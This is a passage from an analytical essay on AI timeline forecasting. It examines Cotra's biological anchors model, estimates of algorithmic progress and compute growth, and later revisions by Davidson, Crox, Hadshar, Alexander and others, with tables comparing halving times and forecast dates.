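*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with Epoch AI's 8 months and a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months, but their agreement is weaker support for a single rate than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure is for training models and Gundlach's is for running them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

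| Estimate | What it measures | Halving time | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Training a transformative model | 24 to 42 months | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training language models | 8 months | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training at fixed model size and data | 18 months | 1.6 |
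| *The Price of Progress* | Using open models | 8 months | 3 |
| MIRI | Training to match earlier models | 2 to 3 months | 16 to 60 |

### Falling loss in 2026

Cotra, now at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has returned to the subject. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

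Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they improve their algorithms, so it tracks effective compute as a whole. The sevenfold acceleration therefore can't be attributed to algorithmic progress alone. Separating the effects of compute and algorithms requires knowing how much compute each model used.

The LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and a larger compute budget took effect almost together. If so, the slow years before the break and the fast months after it are parts of one trend, and neither period gives the underlying rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, quotes a METR employee who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of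 the acceleration in AI research.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no matching break in its trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

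### Why the halving times were too long

Cotra's reasons for lengthening the halving times have held up poorly. She expected slower progress on general abilities than on narrow benchmarks, but language models improved at least as fast as image classifiers, which are far less general. She worried that progress would have to happen on several problems separately, but the transformer helped with many tasks at once, and combining many benchmarks gives a higher rate of progress than text prediction alone. Her concern about direct targets is harder to test because researchers optimize text prediction and benchmark scores directly, so even these broad measures could overstate progress toward a transformative model.

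Scott Alexander gives another explanation in Astral Codex Ten. He argues that researchers had already found most of the savings for matching AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target, whereas frontier AI is a hard target with much left to improve. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

Erdil and Besiroglu report a range of that size, but it gives his explanation little support. In their fitted model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 6.7 months for 80% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.7 months for 88%. Almost the whole range comes from the step to 88%, which is slightly above the roughly 87% that the best models trained without extra data had reached. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by about 30%. Hernandez and Brown likewise found similar halving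 times for AlexNet's accuracy (16 months) and for the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later model (17 months).

AlexNet's first guess was correct about 63% of the time. For that accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu's model implies a halving time of 7 to 8 months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured for the same target. The choice of method therefore affects the estimate more here than the difficulty of the task does.

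Part of the error also comes from Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving times. At 3x a year, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. The AlexNet trend gives 0.75 doublings a year, and Cotra's halving times give 0.29 to 0.5. Her adjustment therefore accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of the shortfall, and the AlexNet figure she started with accounts for the rest.

### Changes of paradigm

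Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objected in 2021 to the idea of a steady halving time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay he wrote as a fictional dialogue, he argued that developers will reach human-level AI through different methods that use computation differently, rather than by running today's methods more efficiently.

Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's attempt to test Cotra's assumption on the past. If the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, techniques from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its computation. By the same assumption, techniques from 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. Yudkowsky considered both results absurd.

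He attributes to Open Philanthropy the reply that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress, and that anyone who expects faster progress can raise it. Cotra's report makes the related argument that computation and understanding can substitute for each other. A developer with no insight could in principle re-run evolution, so every later discovery counts as a way to get the same result with less computation.

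This answers the claim that a new paradigm doesn't fit the model at all, since any saving can be written as a multiplier, but it doesn't justify a particular halving time. Yudkowsky's examples concern the size of the multiplier, and later evidence supports him on that. With Ho's halving time of 8 months, matching GPT-2 with techniques two years older would take 8 times the computation instead of twice. Gundlach's experiments suggest that even this average includes a large jump, because most of the measured gain came from one new design.

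Mark Xu, a commenter on the essay, offered another defense of the focus on computation. He suggested that each algorithm improves with more computation only within a certain range, after which returns diminish sharply. In his view, new algorithms mainly extend that range, so performance can keep rising with computation at roughly the same rate. If so, old methods can fail Yudkowsky's tests while overall progress stays smooth, as long as researchers keep finding the next method in time.

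A new paradigm could also need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than earlier approaches. Yudkowsky thought it would more likely need less. In 2026, Alexander judged that no such shift had yet occurred and that progress had stayed mostly smooth and measurable. He saw one break in this trend around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering, but considered it too small to count as a new paradigm.

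## How far the forecast moves when the inputs change

In 2020 Cotra estimated a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median date of about 2050. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chance for 2036 to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. These are her own probabilities, not outputs of the spreadsheet, and her main reasons for changing them had little to do with growth rates.

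### Requirement and growth in the 2022 update

Cotra listed seven reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, roughly in order of importance. The first three lower the amount of computation required:

- She had pictured a model that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the development of everything else. If building an AI scientist takes the field ten more years, a tenfold speed-up cuts that to one.
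- A model that automates AI research might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. It could then train mostly on short tasks, which need less computation.
- She put significant weight on simply scaling up language models. These get feedback about once per second of subjective time, compared with an average of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor.

In Cotra's neural-network anchors, the compute required for training is proportional to the interval between pieces of feedback, so shortening that interval from 32 seconds to one second cuts the requirement by a factor of 32. In the worked example, where effective compute grows tenfold every 2.7 years, that reduction equals about four years of growth. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, however, raised the requirement for a model of a given size, because it found that training data should grow in proportion to model size,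 faster than Cotra had assumed.

The fourth and last items on Cotra's list of reasons for the ten-year shift concern growth inputs. The last is a correction to FLOP per dollar by a factor of 9.4. At the worked example's growth rate, it brings the date forward 2.6 years, from mid-2035 to late 2032. The effect is larger around the model's median date, because by then spending has nearly reached its ceiling and effective compute grows more slowly. The fourth is that investment and AI itself would probably speed up research, but Cotra gave no new growth rates for this, so nobody can divide the ten-year shift exactly between requirement and growth.

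Spending growth also affects the shape of Cotra's forecast. Her 2022 probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. When readers called that drop too steep, Cotra replied that the spending boom couldn't last, because by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be paying tens of billions of dollars for a training run and would struggle to keep increasing that amount quickly. One reader answered that nobody can be sure the slowdown will come around 2040, and that uncertainty about its timing should smooth the curve.

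### Progress that responds to investment

Cotra described her original projections of price, spending and algorithms as simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into". Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised her, suggested making progress depend on research investment instead. If AI products earn a lot of money, companies will invest more in better chips and algorithms, and progress will be faster than the past trend. AI systems could also do part of the research themselves.

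Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, includes both effects. It multiplies the same three quantities as Cotra's.

Davidson calculates the growth of algorithmic efficiency and of FLOP per dollar from research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by a certain factor, but each improvement takes more work than the last, so steady progress requires ever more research. As the largest training run grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. This increases research effort and speeds up further growth.

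He applied the model mainly to the period between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. In a simple version without automation, effective compute grows about 5x a year at first and 2.5x a year later, and the period lasts eight years. Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthens the period to about 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research shortens it to about five.

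When Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the requirement, his median date was 2043, ten years earlier than hers. Automation accounts for only part of that difference. His model also allows higher spending on the largest training run, and it lets developers achieve full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run their models.

So far, AI has sped up AI research only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, estimates that AI makes engineering work at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labor, and progress also depends on computation for experiments and larger training runs. If effective compute in the worked example grew 1.2 times as fast from 2026 onward, the model would become affordable about a year and a half earlier. In Davidson's model, most of the effect comes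 later, when AI can do a large share of the research.

Tying progress to investment can also make the forecast later. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments. They write this as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute, and β and λ are positive constants. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If experimental compute and training compute grow together, halving the growth of compute therefore halves algorithmic progress too.

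Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would affect the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Under OpenAI's projections of slower compute growth, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. Their main model leaves out research labor, so it rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers. Adding human labor changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth slowing the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

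Cotra expected physical compute growth to fall after 2025 from about 5.3x a year to 1.9x a year, but she left the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged. If experiments are the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should slow by more than 60%, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

### The forecasting tournament

The lowest outside estimates of growth come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three questions were close to Cotra's growth inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar converted their median answers into inputs for Cotra's model:

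| Input | Cotra, as of 2022 | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and calculated the chance that training would be affordable. The aggressive and conservative rows combine the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges.

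| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Slower spending growth made the largest difference. If $35 million doubles every 8.4 years, the largest run in 2050 costs about $300 million, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. Slower price declines made the second-largest difference. The tournament asked about the retail price of ordinary processors, so forecasters had no reason to count savings specific to machine learning. They were also less optimistic than Cotra about new technologies such as optical computing. Their shorter algorithmic halving time offset little of these two effects.

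By 2023 the superforecasters' spending forecast was already wrong. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. Epoch's estimate of FLOP per dollar, based on chip specifications, was also above both Cotra's number and the superforecasters' entire 90% range. Some forecasters had used outdated data and predicted future prices above current ones. Hadshar found these errors striking because the superforecasters made their forecasts after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date.

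In a separate personal assessment, Hadshar expected Cotra to be closer to the truth on prices and spending, and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. Hadshar's inputs were a $650 million training run in 2025, spending that doubles every three years, and algorithmic halving times of 1.3 to 2.3 years. These gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%. One reader objected that the compute requirement matters far more than these inputs. With a requirement distribution this reader considered reasonable, and Cotra's growth inputs unchanged, the median would be about 2030.

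With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament the superforecasters themselves put the chance at 3.75%. That survey defined transformative AI by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

### Faster growth rates

Hobbhahn thought several of Cotra's assumptions made her dates too late. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he proposed replacing her fixed halving times with distributions that change over time.

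In the worked example, without the ceiling on algorithmic gains, a halving time of 1.5 years instead of three brings the date forward by 3.3 years, while a halving time of six years delays it by only 2.4. The delay is limited because spending and price-performance keep growing even when algorithmic progress is slow. Uncertainty about the halving time therefore adds somewhat more early dates than late ones, which a fixed halving time leaves out.

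Hobbhahn's one disagreement that pointed to later dates was that he thought Cotra expected hardware to improve too quickly. In a note added to the post in December 2023, he wrote that he was probably wrong, because hardware progress looks faster after accounting for lower numerical precision and the specialized circuits in AI chips.

In February 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data. Under the original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year and AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4x to 5x a year for physical compute and 3x for algorithms, or roughly 12x together. Changing only the growth rates moved the date to late 2034. The shift is small for such a large change, probably in part because Crox entered the new rates conservatively and the model limits the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use.

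Crox's second change lowered the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He estimated that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then calculated the requirement from the size of those systems, using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows after 2025 and settled on about 2030 as an overall estimate.

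The lower requirement alone moved the date by eight years, compared with five to six years for faster growth. The lower requirement also depends on a rougher estimate, since Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible for the share of research tasks that AI could automate.

### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

Scott Alexander drew a simpler conclusion from Crox's work in his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten. He judged that Cotra's main error was the rate of algorithmic progress, and that correcting it alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but he doesn't mention that this date also depends on the lower requirement. Changing only the growth rates gives 2034.

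Alexander compares expected growth in effective compute of 3.6x a year with actual growth of 10.7x. He puts expected algorithmic progress at 1.3x a year, which leaves 2.8x for physical compute. The actual figures are 3.0x for algorithms and 3.6x for physical compute. On these numbers, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

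The split is more even with Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025. She expected physical compute to grow 1.9x a year and algorithms to improve 1.26x a year (a three-year halving time), for a total of 2.35x. These rates fall short of 3.6x for physical compute and 3.0x for algorithms, with algorithms accounting for 57% of the shortfall and physical compute for 43%.

But that comparison sets her growth rates for after 2025 against data mostly from 2020 to 2025. She expected physical compute to grow 5.3x a year in that earlier period, but it grew more slowly. She therefore underestimated algorithmic progress by more than the total shortfall, and her overestimate of physical growth offset part of that error. Alexander is right about the period the data cover, but whether his verdict holds after 2025 depends on how long physical compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

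His claim about a single correction can be tested on the worked example, which needs 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At the faster algorithmic rate below, the compute needed halves every eight months from 2020. The hard stop is Cotra's ceiling for this anchor, a hundredfold gain.

| Change to the worked example | Training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | mid-2035 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6x a year after 2025 | about 2031 |
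| Algorithms halve the requirement every 8 months, no ceiling | about 2028 |
| The same, with a hard stop at 100x | about 2034 |
| Both faster rates, no ceiling | about 2027 |
| Both faster rates, with a hard stop at 100x | about 2029 |

Without a ceiling, algorithms are 181 times as efficient by 2025, and the faster rate brings the date forward by seven and a half years. With a hard ceiling of 100x, efficiency stops improving in 2024, so only more physical compute can close the remaining gap. In that case, every halving time below about two years gives the same date. Cotra's actual curve slows before it reaches the ceiling, which would make the date even later.

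The ceiling on algorithmic progress matters even more for anchors that require more computation. The medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3e34 FLOP and a ceiling of 1,000x. With Cotra's two-year halving time, the training run becomes affordable around 2043, after algorithms have reached the ceiling. Shortening the halving time to eight months doesn't change that date unless the ceiling is also removed, which moves it to about 2033.

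Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress therefore has the effect Alexander describes only if the ceiling on that progress also rises. Recent progress suggests the ceiling was too low. Faster growth in physical compute moves the example's date by about four and a half years whether or not the ceiling stays.

The two rates may also be linked. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the eight-month halving time can't continue while the growth of physical compute slows to 1.9x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 1.9x is about half the recent growth rate, so algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.7x a year. Without a ceiling, the example's date would be 2029 instead of 2028.

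*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes the verdict more broadly, arguing that Cotra's serious error was the requirement and that much of the recent speed-up came from letting models use more computation while answering. It cites estimates that training GPT-5 took about 5e25 FLOP, compared with 2e25 for GPT-4, whereas earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. A commenter replied that computation used for answering soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

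This explanation overlaps with Alexander's, because a measure based on benchmark scores can count an improvement as algorithmic progress when models score higher without more training compute. The argument about the requirement is harder to settle, because nobody has yet observed how much compute a transformative model needs. It matters less when growth is faster, because at 10.7x a year, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about one year instead of 2.7.

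### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra's own dates have continued to move earlier. Her later reply to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt implied a 25% chance of reaching a milestone weaker than transformative AI by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and a 9% to 11% chance by 2031 or 2032, though the different milestones mean the forecasts aren't fully comparable.

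In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts were already too low. She had expected that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. But METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could already do so for tasks of about 12 hours. METR corrected this estimate in early March and gave a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra raised her forecast for December to more than 100 hours.

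Cotra had relied mostly on the trend from 2019 to 2025, in which the length of these tasks doubled about every seven months. In 2025 alone, it doubled every three and a half months, and she thought that year's trend would have been a better guide.
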